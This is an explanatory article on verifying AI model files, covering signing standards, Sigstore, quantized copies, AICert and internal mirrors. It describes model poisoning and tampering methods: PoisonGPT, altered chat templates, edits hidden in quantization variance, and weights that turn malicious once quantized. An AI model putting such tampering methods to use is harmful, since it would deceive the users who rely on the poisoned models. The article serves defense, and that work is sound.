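A signer creates signatures with a secret private key, and anyone can check them with the mathematically linked public key. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard way to sign models. According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), the signer's software lists all the files in the model, with a hash for each, and signs the whole list. The signed list is saved as a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.

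Signing the complete list matters because some attacks, such as those by `Mir2k` and `timdedid`, used chat templates. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers often sign only some files, such as the weights. An attacker can then alter a template without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole release would prevent this, but according to the paper, publishers on open hubs rarely do so.

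The user also needs to know whose key made the signature. A company can publish its public key or certificate on its own website. Alternatively, it can use Sigstore, a project for signing open-source software that saves publishers from having to guard a private key for years. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe the process:

1. The publisher's software creates a new pair of keys for this one signature.
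2. The publisher logs in through an approved identity provider, such as Google or Microsoft.
3. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the public key to that login identity. It typically expires after about 10 minutes.
4. The software signs the list of files and sends the signature and certificate to a public log. Nobody can quietly remove an entry from this log.
5. The publisher uploads the signature, certificate and proof of the log entry along with the model. It no longer needs the private key.

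The user's software recomputes the hashes of all the files and compares them with the signed list. It then checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry, and confirms that the certificate names the identity the user expects.

The last check, that the signature belongs to the official publisher, is what stops an impostor. Anybody can create a valid signature by logging in with their own email address, so users have to specify whose signature they will accept. In *Signature verification*, for example, IBM tells users of its Granite models to require the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and IBM's own login service. Users have to get these details from IBM, not from a stranger's model card, but a company can record them once and have its software require them for every Granite release.

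The public log also helps the laboratory detect misuse of its login. If someone steals the login and signs a malicious model, the laboratory can find a log entry it did not make, but this doesn't prevent the first victims from downloading the model.

Hashing the files takes most of the time needed to sign or verify a checkpoint. On a powerful server, Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed the 30 gigabytes of files for Llama 3.1 8B in about one second. The 405-billion-weight version, with 2.3 terabytes of files, took 32 minutes. Beyond the hashing, signing took about half a second, and checking a signature took about six thousandths of a second.

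A valid signature does not show how a model behaves. If Mithril had signed PoisonGPT in its own name, the signature would have been valid, and the model would still have given a wrong answer about the moon.

### Who signs models and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs all its Granite 4.0 checkpoints on Hugging Face, according to its *Granite 4 bets big on small models*, although IBM's instructions still describe signing as experimental. IBM's software subsidiary Red Hat signs packaged models that it distributes. OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba do not appear to have announced anything similar for their open models.

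A signature may come from a distributor instead of the laboratory that developed the model. The example in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that NVIDIA signed. The signature proves that the files came from NVIDIA, so the user has to trust that NVIDIA obtained the right model from Meta.

Google has tested automatic signing on Kaggle. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), the hub signed each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, and displayed the result. Only authorized people could sign for an organization. The case study says users no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or a spoofed account, but they still need to know which account belongs to Meta, because an impostor's uploads would also get valid signatures in the impostor's name. An attacker who had stolen a real member's account might get a signature in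 the organization's name.

Hugging Face lets uploaders sign individual changes, but few do. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies that found such signatures on fewer than 2% of models.

Common download tools do not seem to verify model signatures by default. NVIDIA's software for running models compares checksums automatically, but users have to fetch the signature and certificate and check them separately. IBM's users have to install another program to check signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) found that users still had to check signatures on downloaded models manually in July 2026.

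Google (2025) planned to build the signing tool into hubs' upload systems and machine-learning frameworks so that developers would not have to change their code. That autumn, the package record for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still labeled the tool "Alpha". Until ordinary software checks signatures automatically, they will mostly protect people who already take care to check them.

### Compressed and converted copies

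An official hash or signature covers only the files the laboratory published. Many people run a GGUF copy that a volunteer has quantized, meaning stored with fewer bits per weight so that it fits on an ordinary computer. The copy's hash cannot match the original's, even if the volunteer quantized it correctly.

If the volunteer signed the copy, the signature would show who made it but not whether it was faithful to the laboratory's model. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest volunteer could sign a tampered copy just as easily. To check that the copy is faithful, someone has to repeat the conversion from the original weights and see whether the result is identical.

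Liu and Tsai checked whether the conversion could be repeated exactly for the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two had no suitable files, and none of the other 198 recorded everything needed. For 148 of them (75%), the original weights and any calibration data appeared to be available, but there was no full record of how the volunteer had built the conversion program.

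That record matters because computers round numbers in different ways. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits when calculating 1.3 × 1.3 − 1.6. It gets 0.1 if it rounds the product to 1.7 before subtracting, and 0.09 if it rounds only at the end. The conversion program does many such calculations to decide how to compress each block of weights. A tiny difference can change the result, so two honest people can produce different files from the same model.

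A dishonest person could hide changes among these differences. Liu and Tsai estimated that about two million small edits to a model with 1.5 billion weights could pass as normal variation. They also made a few carefully chosen edits that their statistical tests missed, after which the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

Repeating the conversion exactly would reveal such edits, and this seems achievable for new files. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories of converted Qwen models. They reproduced seven on an ordinary PC processor after supplying the rounding setting and the publisher's choice of precision for each part of the model. They never matched the eighth, which was made with an older version of the conversion program.

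Some conversions also use an importance matrix, a file that estimates which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai could not recreate one exactly, even with the same text and the stated software version. When they used their own matrix, 141 of the model's 335 blocks of numbers changed. A volunteer therefore has to publish the matrix itself, not just explain how they made it.

A proposed change to llama.cpp, still open in September 2026, would make most of the tested conversions produce the same result on different processors. In Liu and Tsai's test, it made the model's predictions only 0.06% worse, too little to distinguish from chance. Another tool, ggufpacker, already records what went into the conversions it makes so that others can repeat them.

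Liu and Tsai suggest that volunteers sign a full list of the inputs and settings for each conversion. Other people would repeat the conversion and post the results in a public log, so an ordinary user would only have to look up the file. This check should have exposed both the trojan and the changed templates in `Mir2k`'s files. It would not expose a model that was malicious before conversion. Researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare weights that behave normally at full precision but badly once quantized, and an honest conversion would reproduce the bad behavior exactly.

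### What became of AICert

Repeating further training to check it is rarely practical. AICert, the tool that Mithril Security promised when it published PoisonGPT, instead records the training as it happens.

The user sends the training instructions to a virtual machine with a known set of software. According to Mithril Security, the training program has no outside connection while it runs, so it cannot fetch a different model. A Trusted Platform Module, which is a security component, checks that nobody has altered the system and then certifies the hashes of the starting model, the data and the result. Anyone with the same inputs can compare their hashes with the certificate.

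Mithril Security's *AICert v1.0* described its open-source release as a proof of concept that covered only the further training of existing models. The tool could not certify how a laboratory had trained a model from scratch. No major laboratory or hub appears to have adopted it.

Mithril Security itself says AICert is "not a silver bullet", because someone still has to inspect the code and data. If the data were poisoned, AICert would produce a genuine certificate for a poisoned model. It would also have been little help to the hypothetical school in the PoisonGPT demonstration, because neither the fake GPT-J nor the real one had a certificate.

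Researchers have also designed mathematical proofs of training that keep the data secret. Meiklejohn and colleagues reported in 2025 that none had been shown to work for large models at a reasonable cost.

### Approved models and internal mirrors

An organization can have a few specialists make these checks for everyone. They list the approved models, with a commit hash or file hash for each, and block the rest. The list may not have to be long, since downloads are concentrated in a small number of models.

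For sensitive systems, Unit 42 recommends keeping an internal mirror, where staff scan and verify a model, copy it to the organization's own storage and load it only from there. The copy stays available if the original owner deletes their account, and a stranger who takes over the name cannot change it. Unit 42 also recommends searching the organization's code for model names, including in comments and default settings, because a forgotten line may still fetch a model directly from the hub.

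If the specialists approve an impostor, the mirror will distribute its files to the whole organization, even after the hub has removed them. Somebody therefore has to keep checking the mirror against new malware reports.

Getting a model from a cloud company's catalogue does not fully replace checking that it is official. Unit 42 registered abandoned names that still appeared in Google's and Microsoft's catalogues, uploaded its own test models, and gained access to the servers that ran them. After Unit 42 reported this in February 2025, Google began scanning its catalogue every day and blocking models whose owners had disappeared.

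Rules also need software that enforces them when a model arrives. Kliukovkin studied KServe, an open-source system for running models on groups of servers. Such systems can verify packaged programs before starting them, but KServe downloads ordinary model files from hubs like Hugging Face after those checks. Kliukovkin proposed that KServe's download component compare the files with an approved hash or require a signature from an approved publisher. Requiring a signature allows the publisher's later releases as well, while a hash allows only one exact version.

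The proposal was still under review in July 2026, but speed should not be an obstacle, because calculating the hash during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time. Reading the files again afterwards added up to 53%. Red Hat already supplies a Sigstore tool that can verify a model's signature before a server uses the model, though administrators have to select which servers the tool covers.

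*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which an organization admits a model only after verifying claims about its training and release. Few models on public hubs are signed, and even fewer have a verifiable training record. An organization that adopted the rule today would have to make many exceptions or do without most public models.
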